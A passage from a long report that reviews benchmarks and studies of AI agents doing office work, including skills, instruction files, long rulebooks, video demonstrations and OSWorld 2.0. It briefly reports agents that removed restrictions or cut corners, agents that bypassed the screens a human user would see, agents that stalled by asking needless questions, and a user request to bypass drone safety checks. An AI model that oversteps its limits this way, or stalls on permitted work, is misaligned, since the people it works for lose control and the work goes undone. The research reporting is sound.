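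The end-to-end score also penalises unnecessary work only lightly. Of the 1,663 false alarms across all runs, 60 per cent were requests that somebody had already answered and 28 per cent were requests addressed to a colleague. Of the finished items that Grok 4.7 listed, it treated 88 per cent as still open, yet it came fourth because repeated work doesn't lower the end-to-end score. At the wholesaler, an agent that repeats finished work might pay suppliers twice.

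### Dozens of tasks at once

Employees also have to switch between tasks. Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *CORPGEN*, gave agents up to 46 office tasks in one session lasting several hours. The agents operated ordinary software such as Word and Excel through the screen. As the load grew from 12 to 46 tasks, the share they completed fell in all three systems:

| System | 12 tasks | 46 tasks |
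|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| A hierarchical agent | 25.0% | 14.1% |

The fall that Jaye and colleagues call catastrophic is based on very few tasks. One of 12 is 8.3 per cent and two of 46 is 4.3 per cent, so UFO2 apparently went from one completed task to two, and OpenAI's agent from two to four. Both completed twice as many tasks from a list almost four times as long. If the first 12 tasks were slightly harder or easier than the rest, that alone could change the result considerably.

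The paper proposes four reasons for the decline: the context window fills up, details from one task get mixed into another, tasks depend on each other in complicated ways, and the agent has to keep deciding what to do next. All four are plausible, but the fall in completed tasks isn't enough to determine which matters most.

Jaye and colleagues then built their own scaffolding, CORPGEN, which plans at several levels, hands parts of the work to separate agents and reuses records of tasks it has completed. With it, an agent completed seven of the 46 tasks (15.2 per cent). According to Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, reusing past experience made the largest difference, raising the completion rate from 8.7 to 15.2 per cent, or by three tasks. The same article gives the fall from 16.7 to 8.7 per cent as the result for all three systems, but in the paper it applies only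 to OpenAI's agent.

Microsoft's researchers agreed with human markers about 90 per cent of the time when they judged agents' success from the files the agents had produced, but only about 40 per cent of the time when they judged from screenshots and logs. Benchmarks that rely on screenshots and logs could therefore make agents look better or worse than they are.

### Whether simulated colleagues can stand in for real ones

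A simulated colleague is good enough for some tests. If the carton rule were a clue in Trainee-Bench, the clerk's instructions would contain a line such as "if asked about the Danish invoices, say that the supplier bills by the carton". The test would show whether the agent suspects that something is missing, goes to the clerk and uses her answer. The clerk doesn't need a personality for this, and models can be compared fairly because she gives every agent the same reply.

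In other ways, simulated colleagues such as Sarah Thomas are too helpful. They answer at once and never misremember. A real marketing manager might be on holiday, annoyed by repeated questions, or have her own reasons for wanting a larger advertising budget. Using colleagues who work from a list of replies removes two of the six dimensions of organisational difficulty, incentives and slow replies.

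Sarah is also less helpful than a person would be. The appendix of *The Agent's First Day* reproduces an exchange in which Alice explains that she can't download the handbooks from the company's cloud disk, and Sarah replies with the location of a handbook on the same disk. A human manager would probably have emailed her the file. People also volunteer information. A clerk who hears that an intern is about to start on the Danish invoices may warn her about the cartons before she asks. An agent's score in a simulated company could therefore be higher or lower than its success in a real one, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

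AutoBuddy raises a different problem, because it scores a question as a failure. In one case, the same person sent an employee two requests on the same day. An email told him to send every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more, whatever its due date. A chat message told him to send the unsent overdue invoices. GPT-6 Luna treated the two rules as conflicting, posted a question in the chat about which one applied, and sent no invoices. It scored zero for both requests.

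Chen and colleagues intended these as two separate jobs, and an agent could have done both. Some other questions were unnecessary too. GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material before it would summarise a list of risks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed those tasks in all nine attempts. Still, many managers would rather answer a question than discover that an agent has sent the wrong invoices. The penalty for stopping to ask has a large effect on the ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol found more of the tasks than any other model but came seventh, and stopping to ask accounts for 71 per cent of the marks it lost. If someone had answered and it had then done everything correctly, its score could have risen from 0.54 to 0.87, above the winner's 0.70. That is an upper limit, since the agent would surely have made some mistakes, but its score depended heavily on whether the simulated colleagues replied.

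When language models invent the whole company, they determine what the files look like and which problems come up, as well as what is said in conversation. An invented accounts department may well be tidier than a real one, with no folder named after a manager who left years ago, for example. WorkWorlds has an advantage here because its tasks come from events at a real company, but it has no colleagues who answer questions.

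A direct check would be to give the same agents the same tasks twice, once with simulated colleagues and once with real employees who have the same information. If the agents ranked in the same order both times, researchers could use simulated colleagues to compare models. They could use them to estimate *A* only if the scores were also similar. Trainee-Bench, WorkWorlds and AutoBuddy report no such comparison.

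## Experiments that add or remove written guidance

The most direct way to measure the value of supplied context is to run the same model on the same task with and without a document. WorkWorlds did this with a company's records, and Trainee-Bench did nearly the same with hints. Other researchers have tested instruction files, skill files and invented rulebooks that no model could have seen in training.

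### How the files reach the agent

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md stays in the context window for the whole session, even if it is irrelevant to the task. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The agent sees only the skill's name and a one-line description until it opens that file.

A skill for Danish invoices would therefore take up only a line or two of the wholesaler's context window until a Danish invoice arrived. But if the skill's description said only "foreign currency", the agent might never open the skill.

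*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million publicly available skills, including some duplicates. Most are short, with a median SKILL.md of roughly 1,200 tokens, and 60 per cent of the downloadable folders contained only that file.

### Procedures written by people

To measure how much skills help, Li and colleagues assembled 87 tasks from eight fields. The tasks include comparing hedge funds' regulatory filings and scheduling a factory around machine maintenance, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with skills written by people and automatic pass/fail tests. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffolding on every task, three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

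Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows six of them, with their average cost per run.

| Model and scaffolding | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | $1.73 | $1.67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | $3.08 | $2.99 |
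| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | $5.21 | $6.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | $22.70 | $14.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | $0.84 | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | $0.15 | $0.22 |

Skills made some agents cheaper to run, perhaps because the agents spent less time on approaches that didn't work. But skills more than doubled the cost of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these figures includes the hours people spent writing the skills.

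The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in office work (12.6) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data.

One of the largest gains came from a task on flood risk, in which the agent analyses measurements from American rivers. Agents passed 1.9 per cent of runs without the skill and 68.5 per cent with it. With 54 runs in each condition, that is an increase from 1 success to 37. As a share of the possible improvement, the gain is:

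(68.5 − 1.9) / (100 − 1.9) = 68%

Without the skill, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. According to Li and colleagues, the skill names the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies and gives the exact function calls.

That may be close to giving away the answer. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a flood task from the same benchmark, probably an earlier version of this one. The task's three skills explained how to download the water levels, gave the web address of the official flood thresholds and included code for counting flood days, which together almost spelled out the solution. Li and colleagues ban skills that contain a task's file names, constants or expected results, and use software to check for these, but a skill can pass that check and still describe every step.

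The flood skill also teaches a standard method that a hydrologist would know before starting a new job, so it is a poor test of onboarding. Much of the gain on SkillsBench therefore comes from professional knowledge the models lacked or failed to apply, not from information about a particular workplace.

The choice of tasks probably inflates the average gain as well. Li and colleagues accepted 87 of 400 submissions and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The ten tasks with the largest gains account for almost half of the overall improvement, and the other 77 gained about 10 points on average. The skills were also of higher quality than most, scoring an average of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

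### When the agent has to find the right skill

Liu and colleagues took 84 SkillsBench tasks and made the help progressively less convenient. They also built a collection of about 34,000 public skills for the agents to search. The table gives the pass rates they report in the text.

| What the agent receives | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to read them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
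| The same skills, to read or ignore | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% | – | 33.7% |
| A search of the collection, including the right skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | – |
| A search of the collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

For Claude, the benefit shrank from 20 points to 3. When Claude could choose what to read, it read all of a task's skills in only 49 per cent of runs, and in 31 per cent when irrelevant skills were mixed in. Kimi opened skills more often than Claude but did no better than when it was told to read them, so opening a file is not enough. With only unsuitable skills to choose from, Kimi and Qwen did worse than with none. The differences are small, but they fit Liu and colleagues' view that weaker models are more easily misled.

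Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the obstacle, but their results vary by agent. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened at least one of the task's skills in 99 per cent of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands did so in only 54 per cent. Gemini passed 69 per cent of the runs in which it opened a skill and, by subtraction, about 34 per cent of the others, the same as its pass rate without skills. For an agent like this, a better description at the top of the skill file could matter as much as better instructions.

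Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, the skill called for a more complicated method than the task needed, replaced a better approach the model would otherwise have used, or led the agent to use a tool it couldn't debug. But the largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of 54 runs, so some of these drops may be due to chance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, quotes a drop of 39.3 points from an earlier version of the benchmark and calls for independent replication.

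Long documentation seems to help less than short documentation. Tasks with the longest skill files gained only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for tasks with short or medium-length files. However, only five tasks had the longest files, and files of any length might have helped less on those tasks. *SkillJuror* (2026) describes a better comparison, running the same task with differently organised versions of the same skill.

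### Instruction files in software projects

An instruction file is closer to onboarding than a skill is, because it describes one project instead of explaining how to do a kind of task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help agents fix bugs and add features. Its benchmark has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written an instruction file. Each agent worked without a file, with one it had generated using its recommended command, and with the developers' file. An agent succeeded if its code passed hidden tests.

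| Model | No file | Agent-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. If the developers' files had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 21 per cent of the time. Agent-written files also made no significant difference on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an older set based on popular projects. On the new benchmark, agent-written files raised the cost of a task by an average of 23 per cent, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19 per cent.

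The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher cost. Most agent-written files included an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the agent-written files mostly repeated existing documentation. To check, they let agents write the files and then deleted all other documentation from the projects. With that documentation gone, the agent-written files raised success by 2.7 per cent on average and did better than the developers' files. The files were no longer redundant because the agent could not read the documents they drew on.

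Agents that follow instructions this closely would probably follow outdated ones too, though Gloaguen and colleagues did not test this. If the wholesaler's file still named last year's deputy, an agent that followed it would send every August approval to the wrong person.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and tested both a file that was always loaded and files that the agent could open on demand. Claude passed 53.3 per cent of runs without guidance and 55.6 per cent with either kind of file. GPT-5.5 passed 58.8 per cent without guidance, 56.9 per cent with the file always loaded and 52.9 per cent with files on demand. The experiment had at most 17 tasks for each agent, too few to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculated that it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only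 57 per cent of the time.

Khatri's examination of near misses is more informative. In one, the agent wrote a complete optimisation step for a compiler but left a bug in it. In another, it renewed a login only after a request had failed, although the task required it to renew the login in advance. Khatri argues that these are failures of skill that no description of the project would have prevented.

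One specific warning in a project's file did seem to save time. It was that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, which a colleague would also mention to a newcomer. With the warning, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the fact.

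Despite these results, a workplace may still need instruction files. Much of a software project's context is in the code, where an agent can find it, whereas the carton rule is in the clerk's head. Any code that works also passes the hidden tests, so an agent gains nothing by following the developers' style conventions. At the wholesaler, the equivalent test would check the figures but not whether Maria got her half page.

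The tasks were also unusually clear, because a language model had rewritten each one as a precise specification. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote SWE-bench tasks in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0 to 70.8 per cent and Qwen's from 30.3 to 46.9 per cent, without any instruction file. These gains were much larger than the effect of any instruction file, and they fit OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 did worse on GDPval with shortened prompts. But the model that rewrote the tasks had access to the correct solutions, and although it was instructed not to reveal them, the rewritten tasks may contain hints.

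### New rules in a long document

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use information they can't already know. Experts wrote or collected 500 sets of documents for it. Some describe the laws of a fictional country or an invented programming language, while others are recent product manuals or altered versions of real texts. The documents contain everything needed for the 1,899 tasks, so the model doesn't have to search. In a check without the documents, one model solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks.

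With the documents, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 per cent. Each task has an average of 16.6 criteria, and an answer must meet all of them. If a model met each criterion independently 92 per cent of the time, it would complete only about 25 per cent of tasks with that many criteria (0.92 to the power of 16.6 is 0.25). GPT-5.1 may therefore have understood most of what it read, but missing even one rule, such as a limit on payments, could still cause a problem for a company.

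In one task, the model assists the operators of a drone delivery service. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused. But its alternative plan left out the drone's number, the destination and the airspace request that the manual requires, and it met only two of the four criteria.

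Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had ignored part of the documents in 55 per cent of its failures and misapplied them in 62 per cent, with some answers doing both. All the models did worse as the input grew longer. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined to the task or the documents, and classed only 0.4 per cent as impossible to derive from them, so poorly written tasks do not explain the failures. It also tested twelve methods for helping models use the documents, but they did little better than supplying the full text.

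The ten models all date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. But CL-bench shows that a model given the right document may still fail to apply it. If an agent had the wholesaler's manual in its context window and ignored the 2 per cent tolerance, the failure would count as missing ability, and adding pages to the manual could make the problem worse.

### Guidance that agents write for themselves

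An agent that could write its own useful guidance would need much less help from people. To test whether agents can do this, Li and colleagues had one inspect a task and its files and write skills for it without solving it. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with those skills.

| Model and scaffolding | No skills | Agent's own skills | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
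| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. In one task, calculating the mass of a scanned object, Claude's skill wrongly stated that the measurements were in millimetres. The second session relied on this and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the marking to accept that interpretation too, so it is debatable whether this was a failure. In another task, the agent's own skill worked better than the one people had written, but only because it listed the exact faults to repair.

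However, bad advice can't explain the whole drop. In 10 of the 12 runs by GPT-5.5 and Gemini that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never mentioned its skills. An agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none, yet these two lost more than 11 points. Missing runs could account for about 1 point for GPT-5.5 and 3 for Gemini. The experiment therefore shows that the agents' own skills did not help, but not how much harm their contents did. In the earlier version of the benchmark that *SoK* describes, the average loss was only 1.3 points.

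A guide that an agent writes before it starts work is also unlikely to help much, because the agent has only its training and the files in front of it, and a second session of the same model has both. The guide can save the second session some reading, but it can't add the carton rule. The same agent might write a useful guide after the clerk has corrected its work. The experiments with notes and memory files cover that case, and their results are mixed.

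Agents seem able to adapt what other people have written. Liu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 search their collection of skills and rework what it found to suit the task. Its pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work which comes with no skills, rose from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent. If a company has an old manual, an agent could perhaps turn it into a useful skill in the same way.

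### Noticing that something is missing

When the guidance has a gap, the agent has to notice it and then search, ask or guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' answers to incomplete questions by whether the agent asks for clarification, states an assumption and carries on, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap. Maria can at least check a stated assumption, but she gets no warning when the agent hasn't noticed the gap.

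*LHAW* (2026) removes information from the instructions for long tasks. Some of these gaps are harmless, because the agent can fill them by searching, for example by listing the contents of a folder. For the rest, the paper concludes that current agents have no reliable way to recognise what is missing or to judge when a question is worth the interruption. Some cut corners or removed restrictions instead. The paper recommends asking only when the information is worth more than the interruption costs. In its simplest form, the agent should ask if

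*q* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the probability that its guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of a wrong guess and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it has misunderstood the Danish invoices. A mistaken complaint to the supplier would cost Maria an hour, and the clerk could answer in two minutes. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 60, or 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. But if it hasn't noticed that anything is missing, it will treat *q* as zero and never ask.

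*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would gain if they received the information they ask for. When goals were unclear, answers would raise their success rate by an average of 15.3 points. Answers would do much less to prevent constraint violations. When context was missing rather than ambiguous, the gap in violations was about 34 points, and answers would reduce it by only 0.1 points. One likely reason is that agents ask about what they need to finish the task, not about limits they don't know exist. An agent at the wholesaler might ask Maria which invoices she means and then approve an €8,000 payment that only the finance director may sign.

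Training can make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked a question before answering 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions in the IN3 test set. An agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on that measure, so the paper also reports how often the agent was right to ask or not to ask, which was 83.95 per cent of the time across vague and complete instructions. The pans would be a harder test because Maria's request to reconcile the August invoices isn't vague. The agent would have to suspect that an apparent twelvefold error, month after month, has an explanation that nobody wrote down.

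## Experiments that teach agents by video and demonstration

Colleagues often teach office procedures by showing them. The wholesaler's clerk might need several pages to describe how she matches a Danish invoice, with every window she opens and every column she checks. Recording her screen while she does the July invoices would take hardly any extra time. A recording of a person doing a task, given to an agent as an example, is called a demonstration. YouTube already has plenty of them for common software. To follow one, an agent needs computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

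### From a recording to a usable example

A video contains pictures, but an agent has to produce clicks and keystrokes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, built software that converts one into the other. With the clerk's recording it would work like this:

1. The software samples two frames a second and finds the moments when the screen changes.
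2. A model that can read images compares the frames and infers what the clerk did, for example that she clicked a cell and typed 240.
3. The software discards aimless cursor movements, cuts the rest into short sequences and writes an aim for each, such as "convert cartons to single pans".
4. Before it acts, the agent shortlists sequences by their aims, inspects the actions in each, and puts the most useful one into its context window. If none is relevant, it uses none.
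5. The agent chooses its next action from what is on its own screen, with the sequence as a guide. If its screen no longer matches the sequence, it looks for another.

The second step is error-prone. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer the action taken between two screenshots. Their software clicked and typed on live web pages and saved about 600,000 actions, each with the screen before and after. The trained model inferred the action correctly 91.7 per cent of the time, including the position of a click or the text typed, compared with 70.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. If errors were independent, the chance of inferring ten actions in a row correctly would be 42 per cent for the trained model (0.917 to the power of 10) and 3 per cent for Gemini. The trained model was weakest on typed text, at 86 per cent, which would be a problem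 in an accounts department. A company that records its own staff could avoid having to infer actions by logging their mouse and keyboard as well as the screen.

### The cost of an hour of video

Patel's estimate of a million tokens for an hour of video, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, came without a source or a frame rate. At one frame a second, an hour has 3,600 frames, so his figure implies:

1,000,000 / 3,600 = 278 tokens per frame

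The actual amount of computation depends on the model, the number of frames and the resolution each image needs. In *Video-as-Experience*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) sampled tutorials at one frame a second and a height of 360 pixels, but showed the agent its own screen at a height of 1,080 pixels, with about nine times as many pixels per image. Small figures in a spreadsheet might be unreadable at the lower resolution.

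At Patel's rate, a ten-minute tutorial takes up 167,000 tokens, and a three-hour recording of the clerk would take up three million, three times what a million-token context window can hold. Cutting the video into steps and keeping one frame for each reduces this. If her three hours contained 300 meaningful actions, the frames would take up about 83,000 tokens, and a sequence of five actions would take up only 1,400.

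### Videos shown to an agent at work

In early attempts, tutorials made models perform worse. In *VideoWebArena*, Jang, Li and Zhao (2024) gave models human-made tutorials for two sets of web tasks. Performance fell by 5 per cent on one set, WebArena, and by 10.3 per cent on the other. A year later, Liu and colleagues cut the WebArena tutorials into steps, and the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5 mini rose from 47.3 to 51.5 per cent. Because this model was also newer, cutting the tutorials into steps may explain only part of the difference between the two studies' results.

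Sun and colleagues compared raw and processed video more directly, on a set of short desktop tasks called OSWorld. When they put whole video tutorials into the context window of a model with 9 billion weights, its success rate fell from 43.5 to 38.7 per cent. When the model first turned the tutorials into written guidance, its success rate was 45.6 per cent, although this version had also received extra training.

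The table shows the main results. "Retries" means that the agent checked its own work and could try the task up to three times.

| Study | Model and test | Form of the video | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, WebArena | Selected steps | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, OSWorld tasks with a tutorial | Selected steps | 46.8% | 50.3% |
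| Song and colleagues | OpenAI o3, OSWorld | Steps with reasons | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| Song and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet, OSWorld | Steps with reasons | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | 9-billion-weight model, OSWorld | Whole video | 43.5% | 38.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | The same model with extra training and retries, OSWorld | Written guidance | 45.6% | 50.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash with retries, OSWorld | Written guidance | 67.7% | 68.7% |

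These gains are small. Only 211 of the OSWorld tasks had a suitable tutorial in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so 3.5 points is about seven more completed tasks. The agent completed 45.8 per cent of the same tasks when given the whole video as one long list of steps, slightly fewer than with no video. It completed 44.0 per cent with written tutorials from the web, and a transcript of the video's speech made no difference.

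Speech seems to help when the model can also see the screen. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, the success rate was 46.4 per cent with guidance from silent videos and 50.0 per cent when the model could also hear the narration. They report a 6-point benefit from sound, but that figure compares two different models. If the clerk talks while she records, the agent might therefore get her explanation about the cartons as well as her clicks.

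The Gemini 3.5 Flash result is the most relevant to current agents. Across both of the study's tests, tutorials and retries raised the model's success rate from 56.1 to 62.4 per cent. Retries alone raised it to 60.9 per cent, about three quarters of the improvement. On OSWorld, guidance that Gemini wrote for itself lowered its score slightly, from 67.7 to 67.4 per cent, while guidance from the smaller model raised it by 1 point. The scaffolding made a much larger difference, as Gemini scored 61.7 per cent at the start of this experiment but 78.4 per cent in Google's results, reported in The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

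Results from public tutorials may understate how much a company's own recordings could help, because a strong model has probably already learned how to use LibreOffice. The WebArena results fit this explanation. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agent succeeded 33.9 per cent of the time without the videos and gained 10.2 points with them. On a Reddit-style forum, where it already succeeded 60.2 per cent of the time, it gained only 0.4 points. *LearnAct* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations for phone apps for a similar reason, since phone agents struggle most with unusual apps and tasks. No model has learned the wholesaler's purchasing system from YouTube, so the clerk's recording would contain much more new information.

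### Videos used to train a model

Developers can also train a model on videos before deploying it. Song and colleagues converted 53,125 YouTube tutorials, covering 69 applications, into sequences of actions and trained two small models on them. The OSWorld score of Qwen 2.5-VL, a general model, rose from 1.9 to 13.0 per cent. The score of UI-TARS-1.5, which already specialised in computer use, rose from 27.3 to 31.1 per cent.

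Accurate labels were essential. When a less accurate method inferred the actions from the same videos, training on its labels lowered UI-TARS's score to 23.8 per cent. People can label actions more reliably, but labelling the 22,000 tasks in AgentNet took six months and cost more than $32,000.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, training models on videos raised scores by up to 11.1 points, while showing videos to a model as it worked raised them by at most 3.0. But the trained models started out much weaker, so the study doesn't show which use of video is better. Training on thousands of public tutorials improves an agent's general skill with software, whereas showing it the clerk's recording gives it information about one workplace. A single recording is far too little for that kind of training.

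Sun and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a model to write better guidance from videos. For each tutorial, the model writes several guides. A second set of weights then scores each guide by how probable it makes the actions that a person actually took:

reward = (1 / *T*) × Σ ln *p*

*T* is the number of actions, *p* is the probability of the correct action at each step, and the sum runs over all the steps. Suppose a two-step task is to open the delivery note and enter 240. With a guide that mentions the carton rule, the correct actions have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the reward is −0.46. With a vague guide, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward is −1.61. Training makes guides like the first more likely. The trained agent reached 50.0 per cent on OSWorld, compared with 44.9 per cent for one that had only learned to imitate guides written by Gemini. Training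 took 60 hours on 32 graphics processors, but a developer would only have to do it once for all its customers.

### How well agents operate a computer

A demonstration can't help much if the agent can't carry out the steps. On the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, the best models look close to competent, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 83.4 per cent. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) measured progress through each task as well as the end result, and the same model scored 75.7 per cent. The models' weaknesses included clicking in the wrong place and taking actions unrelated to the current step.

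The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to resemble real work more closely. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and working copies of 31 websites, including ones for email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves following a written guide, finding receipts in several places, looking up employee details in an old report, and responding to an email that arrives while it is working.

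Like Trainee-Bench, the benchmark has two scores, as Epoch AI explains. The full-completion score counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, of which there are about 27 on average, while the partial score also gives credit for unfinished tasks. At launch in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. Steel.dev, which maintains a public leaderboard, lists newer results:

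| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's designers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and marking |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, its developer, on the offline tasks only |

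OpenAI's 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra is therefore a partial score on a subset of the tasks, and is not comparable with the 20.6 per cent at launch. Steel.dev lists no full-completion score for Astra. Another agent, Simular's Sai, had a partial score of 73.0 per cent and fully completed 28.3 per cent, so Astra's full-completion score could be around 30 per cent, although the ratio of full to partial scores varies between models. An August release also changed some tasks and marking, so part of the rise since June may not be due to better models. The best result without Anthropic's modifications still leaves about two thirds of the tasks unfinished.

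Completing long tasks is also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task at launch, or roughly $350 per fully completed task. Sai cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task. Prices may therefore be falling quickly.

Patel thinks the need for repeated practice is partly why computer use has lagged behind programming. Amazon would detect and block agents that practised the same purchase over and over, so developers have to build copies of popular websites first, which still takes a lot of work.

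*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents could usually click and write code well enough. They more often failed because they lost track of requirements, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking the user, or submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. A recording of someone filing an expense claim would show an agent which forms to fill in, but it would not make the agent check them before submitting.

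In other tasks, the agent had trouble carrying out the action itself. On a hotel booking page, a pop-up kept moving, so the close button was elsewhere by the time the agent clicked. A person closes such a window without thinking, but a video of someone doing so would not make the agent any faster.

### What a recording leaves out

A silent recording shows what someone did but not why. When Song and colleagues tested how much the reasons matter, OpenAI o3 stayed at 21.8 per cent on OSWorld with screenshots alone. Adding the actions raised its score to 23.0 per cent, and adding a reason for each action raised it to 24.3 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those reasons afterwards, which works for common software because the purpose of a click is usually obvious. But a model that watched the clerk multiply by twelve might explain that pans always come in dozens, which is plausible but wrong for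 every other supplier.

A recording shows only the exceptions that come up while it is being made, so a recording of Danish invoices doesn't show whether the carton rule applies to one supplier, all foreign suppliers or all pans. A second clip of the clerk leaving quantities unchanged for a French supplier that also sells pans would rule out the last two possibilities, but neither clip would show who signs in August.

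The limits of a worker's authority are even harder to see. Suppose Maria records herself approving payments, and the largest is €3,200. Nothing on the screen would show her €5,000 limit, so an agent that copied her steps could approve a payment of €6,000. The experiments with tutorials measure whether the agent finishes a task, not whether it stops where the person in the video would have had to.

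An agent may also reach the same result in a different way. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that in about a third of the runs examined for safety, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the screens a human user would see, for example by extracting data directly from the browser. This can be faster, but if the clerk checks one of those screens for a warning, an agent that skips that screen will miss the warning.

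## Observations of agents at work

A benchmark's designer decides in advance what the agent needs to know, but in a real workplace nobody has done this. An agent there can break rules its colleagues had never thought of as rules, and its mistakes waste people's time or money. Field studies cover few workplaces, however, and researchers can rarely watch the same agent do the same work with and without help, so these studies are better for finding which kinds of context agents lack than for measuring *C* − *A*.

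### An agent in the team chat

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent, which the paper calls Team Agent, had its own account and a separate memory for each team. A team administrator chose which folders, documents and bug reports it could open, and colleagues could share files with it as they would with a person. It also acted without being asked. It could file a bug report if a chat suggested a fault in the software, or schedule a meeting if people seemed to need one.

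In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams for an average of 45 minutes each. They deliberately included people who liked the agent and people who didn't. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The researchers all work at Google, and some of them built the agent, but the three who did the interviews did not help design it. The developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotations.

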